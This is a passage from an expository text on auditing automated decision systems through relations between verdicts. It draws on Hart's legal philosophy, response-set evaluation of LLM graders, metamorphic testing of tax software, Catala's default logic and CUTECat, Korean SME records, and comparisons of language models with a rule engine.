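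When judges have more discretion, the relation rules out more pairs of verdicts that would pass if each verdict were checked separately. If all four levels were acceptable for both defendants, 6 of the 16 possible combinations would be perverse. If only levels 1 and 2 were acceptable for Adams and only levels 3 and 4 for Brown, checking each verdict separately would rule out every perverse pair.

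If a strict judge heard Adams and a lenient one heard Brown, they could produce the perverse pair without either making a mistake. The defendants might still complain that their treatment depended on which judge they drew. The same pair from a program can't be excused as a difference between judges if the court adopted the program to apply one standard to everybody.

### An answer fixed by authority

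A supreme court's decision is final but can still be wrong about the law, although some people conclude from its finality that the law is whatever the court says it is. Hart compares the court to a game's official scorer. The players must accept the scorer's count, but the scorer must still apply the scoring rule. If a drunk scorer records a run when the batsman never moved, the ruling is final but wrong.

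Hart contrasts this with an imaginary game called "scorer's discretion", in which the only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses, so the scorer cannot make a mistake. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* stresses that Hart did not deny that judges have discretion, only that they have as much as this scorer.

When an auditor tests a program that applies officials' choices, it matters whether a problem lies in the program or in the choices. For example, local officials fill in a table of release levels for the Public Safety Assessment. If a box in the table contains level 2 and the program returns level 3, the program is wrong, regardless of whether the table is sound. If the officials put a lower level in a higher-risk box, the program is right to return it. The counterexample is then a reason to question the table, which the officials can defend or correct.

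If the officials had unlimited discretion, no pair of entries could be a mistake. But public officials usually have to follow laws on equal treatment, and their own policy may commit them to treating higher risk more strictly. To criticise the table, an auditor has to find such a commitment and show that the table breaks it.

### The argument from like cases

Treating people differently for no reason seems wrong even if neither person was entitled to a particular result. Hart discusses this idea in *VIII. Justice and Morality*, another chapter of *The Concept of Law*. He says that people often express the main principle of justice as "treat like cases alike", and adds that different cases should be treated differently. Applied to a judgment system, the argument has three premises:

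1. Like cases should be treated alike.
2. These two cases are alike in every respect that matters.
3. The system gave them different verdicts.

It follows that the system treated someone in a way it should not have. The argument does not assume that any one verdict is correct. It also covers Adams and Brown if we change it slightly to say that a case at least as serious as another in every respect that matters should not get the milder verdict.

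The principle of treating like cases alike is of no use until someone says which similarities count. *Hart on the role of justice in the concept of law* (2022) accordingly divides Hart's idea of formal justice into the principle itself and the legal criteria that determine which cases are alike.

### Must like cases get the same verdict?

Treating like cases alike doesn't always require identical verdicts. A school with one place left and two equally qualified applicants may hold a lottery. The applicants get different results, but most people would say the school treated them alike because it gave them the same chance.

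Random choice can favor the defendant with the worse record. Suppose a program in effect tosses a coin for each of two borderline defendants. In a quarter of such pairs, it will release the defendant with the longer record and refuse the one with the shorter record. If the standard permits this, the auditor has to run each case many times and check that a worse record never brings a better chance of release.

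A standard may not permit deciding each borderline case at random, however. Jailing one defendant and releasing another on separate coin tosses would be hard to justify to the one in jail. A court could instead toss one coin to choose between a strict and a lenient standard, then apply the chosen standard to everybody. It would then never jail one defendant while releasing another who had a stronger case for jail against them.

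Another objection is that a judge can be consistently wrong. Consistency is therefore not enough to show that a judge is right, but unequal treatment is still a failure.

Repairing an inconsistency can make a system less accurate. Suppose the law entitles two families in identical circumstances to a benefit, and a program accepts one and refuses the other. A developer could make the program consistent by having it refuse both, but it would then be wrong about two families instead of one. The developer needs to find out what the law requires before choosing a repair.

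### Are the cases really alike?

Moral particularists hold that a detail can count in favour of an action in one case and for nothing, or against it, in another. For example, having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender, but perhaps not if the lender stole it from a library. On this view, no list of relevant details is complete, so an auditor can never be certain that an edit changed nothing relevant.

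Hart similarly says that a court can decline to follow an earlier decision by finding a legally relevant difference between the two cases, and he thinks nobody can list all such differences in advance. In the bail example, one such difference could be that Brown missed the second court date because of a car crash on the way there.

How much this objection matters depends on what the program can read. If the record contains only the number of missed dates, the program cannot have used information about the crash. If the program reads a full account of each defendant's history, the auditor must make sure that no edit adds or removes an excuse. The objection therefore applies more to the moral stories that van Nuenen and Sachdeva rewrote than to a form with four fields.

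Hart argues that a rule can bind people even if nobody can list all its exceptions, and he rejects the conclusion that there are no real rules, only decisions. Someone who has promised to visit a friend may break that promise in order to care for a person who is dangerously ill, but that doesn't make every promise optional. Hart writes, "A rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule." Holton's *The Exception Proves the Rule* develops a logical framework in which this position is coherent.

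An auditor can treat relations the same way. A violation counts as a failure unless someone can name a difference between the cases that matters under the standard and that the program could have read. Saying that such a difference might exist is not enough, because that would excuse any pair of verdicts.

### Do the verdicts really differ?

A program that answers "yes" to one case and "no" to an equivalent one may have rated both answers as reasonable each time and picked one only because the question required a single answer. Whether the different answers show a change in judgment therefore depends on how the auditor asked the question.

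*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in language models that grade other programs' outputs. When developers compare such a grader's ratings with people's, they usually require each person to pick a single rating, which is called forced choice. The alternative is to ask each person for a response set, which is every rating they consider reasonable.

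Making people choose one verdict hides whether they also consider the other reasonable. Suppose 100 people say whether a comment is toxic, and they split 50 to 50. Half may think that only "toxic" is reasonable and the other half that only "not toxic" is, so either verdict contradicts half of them. But the same split could occur if all 100 think both answers are reasonable and pick one at random, in which case neither verdict contradicts anyone.

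An earlier version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, proves that nobody can recover the response sets from forced choices alone unless the task offers a separate option for each possible set. For a yes-or-no question, the designer can add "maybe" and tell people to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. In the paper's simulations, one rating per item with this option was as effective for selecting graders as three ratings per item without it.

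People and programs may also settle doubtful cases differently, which can make a good program look bad. In an invented set of 100 comments, 30 are clearly toxic, 30 are clearly harmless, and 40 could reasonably go either way. When forced to choose, people call the 40 doubtful comments harmless. One program gets all 60 clear comments right but calls the doubtful ones toxic, so it agrees with people on 60 comments. Another gets 20 of the clear comments wrong but calls the doubtful ones harmless, so it agrees on 80. A developer who went by agreement would choose the second program despite its 20 clear mistakes.

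Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters with 11 real rating tasks and 9 commercial language models. They judged each grader by how well it did the tasks developers would use it for, such as deciding which outputs to block. In the largest gap they found, the grader that looked best under forced choice performed 31% worse than the one selected using response sets. In an illustration in lguerdan's code repository for the project, forced choice ranked the best grader, OpenAI's o3-mini, fourth.

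Response sets give an auditor a practical way to estimate the acceptable set for a case. The auditor must still choose a threshold, such as accepting a verdict if at least a fifth of qualified people include it. The higher the threshold, the more minority views count as errors. Response sets also describe only one case at a time. Judges could include the program's verdict on Adams and its verdict on Brown in their response sets for those cases, so the auditor would still need the relation to catch the perverse order.

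### Instability at the borderline

Verdicts vary most where the standard is least clear. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) asked four language models to sort conditions taken from rules into those that a fixed check can settle, such as "logs are retained for twenty-four months", and those that need judgment, such as "the disclosure is adequate". The study collected about 22,000 labels for 832 conditions.

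The models agreed almost perfectly on clear examples, with a kappa of 0.92 to 0.99, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On 231 conditions taken from the EU AI Act and from guidance by FINRA, which oversees American brokers, kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. GPT-4o classified 41 of these conditions as ones a fixed check could settle, while Llama-3.1-70B classified 145 that way.

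Individual models also changed their own labels when Rhodes reworded the borderline conditions without changing their meaning. Claude Opus changed 33% of its labels and GPT-4o changed 44%, compared with only 5% and 7% on control conditions. An auditor who searches near the borderline will therefore find many more changed labels, but a system's failure rate there is weak evidence of how often it fails on ordinary cases.

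Rhodes argues that the disagreement between models is a defect rather than a reasonable response to ambiguity, partly because the models gave confident, opposite labels instead of hedging. That argument is weak because the instructions did not allow hedging. A model had to choose one label even if it assessed both as reasonable, like a respondent in a forced-choice survey.

The changes after rewording are better evidence of failure, because a model that settled doubtful cases by a fixed rule would give the same label to two wordings with the same meaning. But a flip between two acceptable labels is less serious than a flip from an acceptable label to an unacceptable one. An auditor can distinguish them by asking the model for its response set, the list of all labels it rates as reasonable, before and after the edit. If both labels appear in both sets, only the model's choice between them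 has changed.

Clearer instructions made the models more consistent but not more accurate. When Rhodes added a decision procedure and worked examples, kappa on the regulatory text rose to between 0.55 and 0.69, but accuracy fell from 88.8% to 57.7%. The accuracy figures are less certain than the agreement figures because another language model supplied the reference labels for the real rules.

The models also made the same mistakes. On rules written for a working AI agent, about 17% of the conditions that all four models called checkable actually needed judgment, compared with 3% for the regulatory text. An auditor should therefore be careful about using a second model to decide whether a verdict is acceptable, because it may make the same mistake as the first.

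### When people disagree about the standard

Sometimes the dispute is over which standard to apply. Harvey and colleagues faced this problem when they audited a motion capture system, which uses sensors to estimate the position and size of a person's bones. They compared the system's measurements with tape measurements, but there is no agreed definition of the length of a forearm. It could be the length of either of two bones, which nobody can see in a living person, or the distance between two points on the skin, which changes as the arm moves.

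Harvey and colleagues borrowed a principle called symmetry from the social study of science. Researchers who follow it analyse rival claims in the same way, as if any of them might be true or false. Harvey and colleagues propose that an auditor provisionally treat each measurement as true and work out what would follow. If a tape measure and sensors disagree, for example, the auditor examines the assumptions behind both instead of taking one as the reference.

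When several verdicts are defensible, an auditor can test a program against each view in turn. Suppose some officials think that bail conditions should depend only on the risk of missing court, while others think that the seriousness of the charge should matter too. If a program treats a defendant more strictly because of a more serious charge, it fails on the first view and may pass on the second. If it treats a defendant more leniently because of an extra missed court date, it fails on both. The auditor can report the failure over missed dates without taking a side, but should report the failure over the charge together with the view it depends on.

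Symmetry does not determine which views the auditor should include. If the auditor includes enough of them, every verdict will be acceptable on at least one view. Someone must first rule out the indefensible views, just as, in Hart's example of setting a "fair rate", someone must rule out rates that would hold the public to ransom.

### Testing whether an evaluator knows a rubric

de Wynter (2026), in *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators*, offers a way to test an evaluator, such as a grading program, without any labelled examples. The method assumes that each case has a true label, which follows from a rubric and a rule for combining its criteria. For instance, a shop might grant a refund if at least two of three things are true: the product was faulty, the customer has a receipt, and the complaint arrived within 30 days.

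The evaluator labels a case and must then produce a similar case with the same label. A checking program chooses at random between two challenges. One tests whether the new case gets the same answer on every criterion in the rubric. The other tests whether each relevant part of the original case has a matching part in the new one. An evaluator that fails the challenge fails the test on that case; otherwise it goes on to another round.

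De Wynter proves that an evaluator that does not know the label passes r rounds with probability (1/4)ʳ, which is about 1.6% for three rounds. In an experiment with artificial data, a decision tree passed in 100% of cases that followed the rule it had learned and in 5% of cases that followed a different rule. The figures for o3-mini were 81% and 28%.

No agreed rubric fixes the true verdict in a bail decision. De Wynter says that users can supply their own rubric and combining rule, but that the guarantee then applies only to that rubric and rule. If a county supplies its own policy, the test can show that a program has learned it, but not that the policy is right or that a defensible verdict outside it is a mistake.

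### What to write down before the search

Auditors who see the results before deciding what counts as a failure can always find a reason to count a striking difference or excuse an embarrassing one. They can avoid this by counting a difference as a failure only if they recorded, before the search, why no defensible standard could produce it. The table shows what such a record might contain for the test of Adams and Brown.

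| What to record | Entry for the bail test |
|---|---|
| Requirement | A defendant with more missed court dates must not get a lower release level |
| Basis | The county's policy treats missed dates as a reason for more supervision |
| Permitted difference | The number of missed dates; every other field stays the same |
| Known exceptions | Excused absences, so the test leaves out records that mention one |
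| Order of verdicts | Levels 1 to 4, from mildest to strictest; equal levels pass |
| Smallest difference that counts | One level |
| Random choice | The policy does not allow it |
| Repeated runs | 20 runs per case, comparing the median levels |
| Disputes | A bail judge rules on proposed exceptions without seeing which results they would excuse |

Rhodes shows the value of deciding in advance how to interpret a result. Before testing the more detailed instructions, Rhodes stated that a drop of more than 5 percentage points in the share of contested conditions would support the objection that the original instructions had caused the disagreement. The share fell by 30.9 points. Rhodes reported that the result had crossed the limit, then used the accuracy figures to argue that the models agreed more without becoming more accurate. Readers can weigh that argument because they know what the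 test was meant to settle.

A search will also turn up differences that nobody anticipated. The auditor should list them separately, ask the people responsible for the standard whether they are defensible, and test any new requirement on fresh cases. If someone proposes a new exception, the auditor should report the number of failures with and without it. Otherwise, the parties may argue about what counts as an error only after people have been harmed, as happened in Arkansas over a program that allocated home care hours.

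## Searching rule-based systems

A rule-based system, such as the Arkansas program that allocated home care hours, always gives the same verdict on the same input, so one run per case is enough, and chance can't explain a pair of verdicts that breaks a relation. Finding such a pair among billions of possible cases is difficult. An auditor can try cases at random, use a solver to work out which cases to try, or compare the system's verdicts with those from another source.

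### Random search in tax software

Mistakes in tax software can cost its users money. The US Tax Court held in *Langley v. Commissioner* (2013) that misusing tax preparation software, even by accident, is no defence against penalties. *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues, 2022) describes TENFORTY, a testing tool named after the US tax form 1040. The researchers used it to test the versions of OpenTaxSolver, a free open-source program, for the tax years 2018 to 2021. The 2020 version has 110 input fields and about 6,000 lines of code for federal tax.

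Working out the correct result for even one tax return takes legal and accounting expertise. The researchers avoided this oracle problem by comparing invented taxpayers with one another. One of their examples is a relation between two taxpayers who differ only in age:

∀x, y: (x ≡ₐ y) ∧ (x.age ≥ y.age) ⟹ F(x) ≥ F(y)

Here x and y are tax returns, and x ≡ₐ y means they match in every field except possibly age. F is the federal refund, which is negative if the taxpayer owes money. The formula requires the older taxpayer's refund to be at least as large as the younger one's, because US law gives people a larger standard deduction from age 65.

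The relation depends on every other field staying the same. The earned income tax credit is a payment for workers on low and moderate incomes, and in 2020 a worker without children lost it at 65, so a real person's refund could fall at that birthday. But the amount of credit claimed is a separate field on the return, so both taxpayers in the pair have the same amount, and the relation still holds for the program.

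With the help of tax experts, the researchers wrote 16 relations for 2020. Two concern age and blindness, four the earned income credit, two the child tax credit, four the education credit, and four itemised deductions, which are expenses that a taxpayer lists instead of taking the standard deduction. Several relations require an ineligible claim to have no effect. For example, a married couple filing jointly could not get the earned income credit in 2020 if their income was above $56,844. Two joint returns with incomes above that limit that differ only in whether they claim the credit must therefore produce the same refund.

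Two of the relations compare four taxpayers. One involves a couple earning up to $160,000 and another earning between $160,000 and $180,000, a range in which the education credit is less generous. If both couples increase their claims for the credit by the same amount, the lower-earning couple's refund must rise by at least as much as the other couple's.

The researchers adapted the relations to the other tax years mainly by changing the thresholds. For instance, the income limit for the earned income credit was $54,884 in 2018 and $57,414 in 2021.

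### Sampling instead of testing everything

Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues point out that the general problem of finding a violation is PSPACE-hard. Their notation can combine "for every taxpayer" with "there is a taxpayer", so it can encode a standard family of hard logic problems. No known method solves all of those problems without taking exponentially longer as they grow. The 16 relations use only "for every", which is easier in theory, but there are still too many cases to try them all. Forty yes-or-no fields alone allow about 1.1 trillion different returns. At TENFORTY's speed of roughly 40 tests a second, trying each once would take about 870 years.

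TENFORTY samples the returns instead:

1. It randomly changes a seed return, within the relation's conditions, to make a source case.
2. It changes the fields that the relation allows to differ, to make a follow-up case.
3. It runs OpenTaxSolver on both. If the results miss the requirement by more than $1, it records a failure. If the gap is the largest so far, the source case becomes the seed for the next round.
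4. If the pair passes, it tries another follow-up for the same source case, and moves on after 90 passes.

The number 90 comes from a statistical test. If fewer than 95% of a source case's follow-ups would pass, the chance of 90 passes in a row is below 1%. Passing all 90 gives only weak assurance about rare failures, because a source case that fails on one follow-up in a thousand would still pass them all about 91% of the time. The test also covers only the source cases that TENFORTY drew.

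The researchers ran the search for 15 minutes on each relation, repeated it ten times and averaged the results. The search typically ran about 36,000 tests on each relation between two taxpayers and about 18,000 on each relation between four. The 2018 and 2019 versions passed every test. The 2020 version failed on seven relations and the 2021 version on six.

| Requirement | Failures in 2020 | Failures in 2021 |
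|---|---|---|
| Couples filing separately gain nothing by claiming the earned income credit (in 2021: lose nothing) | 16,381 of 19,936 | 0 of 32,343 |
| Couples filing jointly above the income limit gain nothing by claiming the earned income credit | 18,258 of 18,258 | 16,556 of 16,556 |
| Couples filing separately gain nothing by claiming the education credit | 15,744 of 19,596 | 15,886 of 16,989 |
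| Couples filing jointly with $180,000 or more gain nothing by claiming the education credit | 18,166 of 18,193 | 16,494 of 16,528 |
| For couples filing jointly with up to $160,000, a larger education credit never lowers the refund | 33 of 18,096 | 33 of 16,492 |
| Medical expenses of up to 7.5% of income have no effect | 15 of 36,160 | 5,508 of 27,348 |
| Itemised deductions above the standard deduction never lower the refund | 10 of 36,235 | 8 of 32,363 |

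The failure rates describe randomly generated returns, so they do not show what share of real taxpayers the errors affected.

### The earned income credit

The 2020 version of OpenTaxSolver did not properly check eligibility for the earned income credit. It failed every test on couples filing jointly above the income limit, and most tests on couples filing separately, who could not get the credit that year. People use tax software partly because they don't know the rules, and after *Langley* they cannot blame the software for the penalty. This weakens a reply developers might make, that users are responsible for claiming only what they are entitled to.

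The law then changed to allow couples filing separately to claim the credit in 2021, so the researchers no longer required that a claim make no difference to the refund, only that it not reduce it. The 2021 version passed all 32,343 tests of the new requirement, although nobody had corrected the code. It still failed every test on the income limit.

The overview in the 2022 paper reverses these two results for 2021, but its detailed table gives the figures above. The discussion after the table also reports that the change in the law removed the failure for separate filers. The follow-up paper, *Metamorphic Debugging for Accountable Software* (Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and Trivedi, 2024), reports the same.

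### Describing when failures occur

Developers can't easily see what thousands of failing pairs have in common, so TENFORTY trains a decision tree, a model that sorts cases by applying a series of simple tests. Each training example lists the fields of both returns in a pair side by side, with the label "passed" or "failed".

For couples filing separately in 2020, the tree showed that the earned income test failed unless income was below $16,720 and the refund was below about $80, so some very small refunds were correct even with an ineligible claim. The follow-up gives the income threshold as $167,000, probably a misprint. For couples filing jointly above the income limit, every test failed, so the conditions of the relation already described the failures and no tree was needed.

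In the tree for medical expenses, failures occurred when a user chose to itemise and entered more than $13,487. OpenTaxSolver's 2020 version introduced the choice between itemised and standard deductions, and the researchers suspect that the new code skipped an eligibility check. They also trained trees on records of which parts of the code ran, and these trees can point a developer to particular lines.

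A decision tree summarises the sampled failures and may not show their real cause. The legal threshold for medical expenses is 7.5% of income, so checking it means comparing two fields, but each question in an ordinary tree tests only one. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues acknowledge that such a tree can become large and hard to interpret when the true condition combines fields. The $13,487 boundary may therefore be an artefact of the incomes TENFORTY happened to sample.

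Random search needs only a set of relations and a program that the auditor can run many times. The auditor doesn't need to see the code, except to trace a failure to particular lines. However, random search often misses errors that occur only under rare conditions. Suppose a program goes wrong only at an income of exactly $10,000, and the auditor draws random incomes to the nearest cent between $0 and $100,000. Each draw has about a 1 in 10 million chance of hitting the error, so 36,000 draws have less than a 0.4% chance of finding it. An auditor who can read the code would see the number 10,000 and test that value directly, and a solver can automate this.

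### Default logic

Laws often state a general rule in one article and its exceptions in others. In an ordinary programming language, a programmer has to gather these into one block of code and decide what order to check them in. Catala, a programming language for law, instead lets the programmer put each piece of code directly below the article it implements. It combines the pieces using default logic, a formal way of reasoning with rules that hold unless an exception applies.

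Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat (2024), in *CUTECat*, illustrate this with a simplified income tax. The normal rate is 20%. Households with incomes of up to $10,000 pay 10%, and households with three or more children pay 15%. In Catala's underlying notation, the tax rate is

⟨⟨income ≤ $10,000 :- 10%⟩, ⟨children ≥ 3 :- 15%⟩ | true :- 20%⟩

The two exceptions stand before the vertical bar, each with its condition on the left and its result on the right. The general rule stands after the bar, and its condition is "true" because it always applies unless an exception does. Catala works out the rate as follows:

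- If no exception applies, it uses the general rule. If the general rule has a condition that is not met either, there is no result, and the program reports an error.
- If exactly one exception applies, it uses that exception.
- If two or more exceptions apply, it reports a conflict, even if they give the same result.

### Searching every path

The tool CUTECat searches for inputs that make a Catala program report an error. It uses concolic execution, which combines runs on concrete inputs with symbolic reasoning about the conditions those runs meet. The symbolic part relies on a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic constraints or shows that none exist. Researchers have also adapted concolic execution to neural networks.

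CUTECat first runs the tax program on a household with no income and no children. During the run, it records the conditions that income is at most $10,000 and that there are fewer than three children. It then reverses the last condition and uses the solver to find a household with an income of at most $10,000 and at least three children. The solver returns an income of $0 and three children, and CUTECat runs the program on that household.

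CUTECat has now covered both outcomes of the condition on children for low incomes, so it goes back and reverses the condition on income. The solver returns an income of $10,000.01 and two children. Reversing the condition on children once more gives the fourth household.

| Run | Income | Children | Exceptions that apply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | 0 | Low income | 10%, so the tax is $0 |
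| 2 | $0 | 3 | Low income, large family | Conflict |
| 3 | $10,000.01 | 2 | None | 20%, so the tax is $2,000 |
| 4 | $10,000.01 | 3 | Large family | 15%, so the tax is $1,500 |

These four runs cover every path through the program, meaning every sequence of steps that its conditions allow. The search is sure to finish because Catala programs have no loops that could repeat indefinitely.

### A gap in the law

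The second household is a counterexample to the requirement that the program return a tax for every household. The problem is in the imagined law, since each exception in the code matches one of its articles. The law sets a 10% rate for low incomes and a 15% rate for large families, but no article specifies which rate applies to a large family with a low income. The household in the counterexample has no income, so it owes nothing at either rate. With an income of $8,000, it would owe $800 at 10% and $1,200 at 15%.

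Goutagny and colleagues leave the choice of rate to lawyers, who might find precedents for resolving ambiguities in the taxpayer's favour. A programmer can then add the chosen priority to the code. In an ordinary programming language, the programmer might have written "if income is at most $10,000, charge 10%; otherwise, if there are three or more children, charge 15%". The programmer would then have settled a legal question by accident, because the program would charge the family 10% without reporting a problem.

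The same example contains an error that CUTECat does not report. As printed in the paper, the article on low incomes applies to incomes "less than $10,000", but the code below it uses "at most $10,000". A childless household with an income of exactly $10,000 owes $2,000 under the article, but the program computes $1,000. The program returns a valid rate without a conflict, so there is no failure for the solver to find. A lawyer could catch the mistake by checking a test case at exactly $10,000 against the article, but none of the four households has that income.

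CUTECat can also choose round amounts, preferably multiples of $100, so that lawyers can check its cases more easily by hand. Round amounts are less useful for finding an error in a threshold, however, because a case just past the threshold is more likely to reveal it.

### French housing benefits

The largest program that Goutagny and colleagues tested calculates French housing benefits for tenants and has 19,655 lines, including the text of the law. CUTECat generated 186,390 test cases in 6 hours and 37 minutes of processor time and found one conflict. The law has separate provisions for renting a single bedroom and for sharing a flat, and both apply to people who share a rented bedroom with roommates.

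Denis Merigoux, one of Catala's creators, had already found this conflict by hand while writing the program. The public administrations he asked considered the case unlikely and did not say how to resolve it. The search automated a discovery that had previously taken an expert's close reading, but it found no new error.

CUTECat generated some households that could not exist. For example, it placed some overseas households in housing zone 3, although to the researchers' knowledge every French overseas territory is in zone 2. An auditor has to use such facts to restrict the search, or it will waste time on impossible cases and may report conflicts that no real household could face.

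To test whether CUTECat could find new errors, the researchers made 20 faulty versions of the housing program. They deleted exceptions, duplicated them or reversed the conditions of rules. CUTECat found all 20 errors in an average of 0.55 seconds. However, the researchers chose changes that could cause conflicts or missing results, which are the errors CUTECat checks for. The experiment did not include wrong thresholds or rates.

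The tool also handles dates and lists only partially. When it can't translate an operation for the solver, such as adding months to a date, it runs the operation only on the current values, so it can miss paths that depend on the result.

### Using a solver to test relations

CUTECat runs one household at a time, but a solver can also look for pairs of households that violate a relation. A programmer can run two copies of the program, one for each household, and add a check that reports an error if the relation fails. The solver then searches for inputs that trigger the error.

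For example, one requirement might be that earning more must never leave a household with less money after tax. Under the simplified tax law, a childless household with an income of $10,000 pays $1,000 and keeps $9,000. With an income of $11,000, it pays $2,200 and keeps $8,800. The program would be applying the law correctly, so a legislator who objected to this result would have to change the law.

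Testing pairs takes much more computation than testing single cases, because each path for the first household can combine with each path for the second. The 186,390 paths in the housing program would give up to 35 billion combinations. The solver could rule out many of them quickly, but random search may be more practical for testing relations in programs of that size. A solver also needs the code, or a faithful translation of it, which a government agency or its supplier may refuse to provide.

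### Comparing independent programs

If two teams have written programs for the same law, an auditor can run both on the same cases and look for differences. When the programs disagree, at least one must be wrong, unless the law allows both results. Goutagny and colleagues found such a difference within Catala, which can run a program directly or translate it into Python first. The two methods rounded slightly differently on some of CUTECat's test cases. Catala's developers have since received a fix.

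Comparing programs can reveal a missing rule, which is hard to notice by reading the code. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) mentions a Catala program for French family benefits that matched the official online simulator and revealed a rule missing from OpenFisca, an established open-source program for tax and benefit rules.

In 2020, Nel Escher and Nikola Banovic used the same approach to test "Do I Qualify?", a Pennsylvania website that tells people whether they are likely to be eligible for benefits. According to Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues, Escher and Banovic wrote their own program from the official manuals, then ran it and the website on households drawn from census data. The website rejected every household for subsidised child care, although at least 4.6% of them were potentially eligible.

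Many relations would not reveal this error, since a website that rejects everyone can satisfy them. The comparison revealed it because the second program accepted some families.

The drawback is that testers must write a second program, which may contain its own mistakes. Escher and Banovic treated theirs as correct and counted every difference as an error in the website. Even when the two programs agree, both may be wrong, because two programmers can misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way.

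### Comparing a program with records

Bae wanted to test legal programs against answers from people other than the program's author. The study uses a Korean law that defines small and medium-sized enterprises, which get advantages in tax, public procurement and financing. Companies listed on the stock exchange state in their annual reports whether they have this status. Bae wrote a program from the law and compared its results with 10,901 of these statements by 1,677 companies, covering 2015 to 2023. The two matched in 89.1% of cases.

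In the comparison, including one easily overlooked provision raised agreement for 2015 to 2017 from 83–86% to 89–90%. Korea replaced its limits on staff and capital with limits on revenue in 2015, and a transitional provision let companies that had qualified under the old limits keep their status until 31 March 2018. This provision appears in the addenda at the end of the decree, so a programmer who encoded only the main text would miss it.

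The records also provide evidence about a disputed reading of that provision. Companies that outgrow the limits normally keep their status for a three-year grace period. It is unclear whether companies that were above the new limits, and kept their status only through the transitional provision, could then also use the grace period. Bae's program assumes they could not. The two readings give different results for 189 of the yearly statements, of which 130 match Bae's reading and 59 match the other.

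Bae does not treat the statements as ground truth, because companies assess their own status and may misread the law or copy last year's report. Nearly all the companies whose statements fit the other reading had repeated, word for word, the sentence they used while the transitional provision protected them. A company that gives up the status loses the advantages that come with it, so its statement is more likely to reflect careful thought. Still, only a court could settle which reading is right.

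Errors in the records can change the conclusion. Bae used a script to extract each company's status from its report, and the first version got about 2% of the statuses wrong. With those errors, the split between the two readings was close. Bae's reading had a majority only after the corrections. Bae and a second person then checked the corrections by hand.

Bae examined 60 of the 1,183 remaining disagreements and attributed about 32% of the sample to ownership rules that the program leaves out. Another 27% seemed to involve companies that had used their grace period before the data began. Most of the remaining disagreements therefore probably don't come from misreading the law, and an auditor would have to investigate one before reporting it as an error in the program.

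Another risk is adjusting a program until it fits the records. Bae had to decide when the grace period begins and, after looking at the statements, chose the date that fitted better. This raised overall agreement from 87.3% to 89.1%. To check that the choice was not specific to particular companies, Bae split them into two groups, chose the date using one group and tested it on the other. The same date fitted better, with 89.2% agreement against 86.8%. This test cannot rule out a mistake that companies in both groups share.

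Bae also had language models write programs from the law. Programs by Gemini 3.8 Flash matched Bae's own program 2.1 percentage points more often when the model received a fuller set of provisions instead of a fixed list of articles, but they matched the companies' statements only 0.6 points more often. Part of the apparent gain came from reproducing Bae's reading of the law more closely, including where it disagreed with the records.

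### Comparing language models with a rule engine

A program with explicit rules can also serve as the reference for testing a language model. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) compared eight models with a solver-based engine for deciding eligibility, which their company, Aethis, builds. They used 225 cases from two UK immigration requirements, an invented law on spacecraft crews and an invented construction insurance policy, but did not test every model on every case.

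The spacecraft law has a chain of exceptions. Crew members need 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence (A). People aged 60 or over are exempt (B), but not on orbital missions (C). Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is always exempt (D). A person therefore meets this requirement if

A ∨ (B ∧ ¬C) ∨ D

A 59-year-old with 1,000 flight hours and no licence qualifies through D. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected this person in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 answered correctly each time. Opus 4.6 failed on seven of the 68 spacecraft cases. When the researchers ran each of those cases ten times, it got all 70 answers wrong, so its errors were stable enough for others to reproduce at the time.

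A month later, the model available under the same name failed only one of the 68 cases. GPT-5.4 failed two of 58 insurance cases in March but passed all 74 in an expanded set in April. The researchers conclude that a model's past score does not reliably predict its future behaviour. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

The engine scored 225 out of 225, but the researchers measured every system against the engine's own rules. The perfect score shows that the engine follows its rules, as a solver should, but provides no evidence that the rules capture the law correctly. Simpson and colleagues say that they guarantee only correct execution and that translating the law into rules remains the hard problem.

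In one disputed insurance case, three of four model configurations classified a claim as covered by the policy, while the engine classified it as not covered. The researchers counted this as an error by the models, citing a gap in cover described in the commentary to their policy. They may be right, but an author without legal training wrote the expected answers, and no insurance specialist has validated them. When several models independently produce an answer that differs from the reference, an auditor should have someone reread the policy before counting the difference as a model error.

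Faults in a test can also look like errors by a model. An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5.3 a score of 3 out of 11 on one set of cases, but the test program had cut off some replies and counted them as wrong. The corrected score was 7. The researchers also withdrew a claim that GPT-5.4 scored 7 out of 11 with less time to reason, because a new run scored 11 and no saved program could reproduce the original result.

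The researchers then used LegalBench, a public collection of legal questions and answers written by others. A language model read each case and filled in the facts, and the engine applied the rules to them. Together they answered 94.8% of 949 cases correctly. The largest gain over a Claude model working alone was 41 percentage points, on one of three tasks the researchers had chosen because they suited the engine. On six randomly chosen tasks, the advantage over Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was small and not statistically significant.

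GPT-5.4 did much worse on most of the random tasks, largely because of the form of the questions. On one of them, its score rose from 53.9% to 92.9% when the researchers removed the worked examples from the request. Most of those six tasks required little more than classifying a single clause, so the engine had few rules to combine, and its accuracy depended mainly on how well the language model read the text.

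## Searching trained classifiers and scoring models

Lenders and courts also use models trained on tables of personal data, with a row for each person and a column for each trait, such as age or income. Like a rule engine, such a model normally needs only one run per case, but its conditions are learned from past outcomes, so an auditor has no statute to compare them with. Most research on searching these models tests a single invariance relation, which requires the verdict to stay the same when only a person's race, sex or age is changed.

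### A credit pair

Laws and policies forbid many decisions from depending on traits such as race or sex, which researchers call protected attributes. A person whose verdict changes when only a protected attribute changes is an individual discriminatory instance. Let p be the protected attribute, n all the person's other traits, and f the model. Then (p, n) is an individual discriminatory instance if some other value p′ gives

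f(p, n) ≠ f(p′, n)

For models that return a score, *Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay, 2018) counts only score differences larger than a threshold the auditor chooses.

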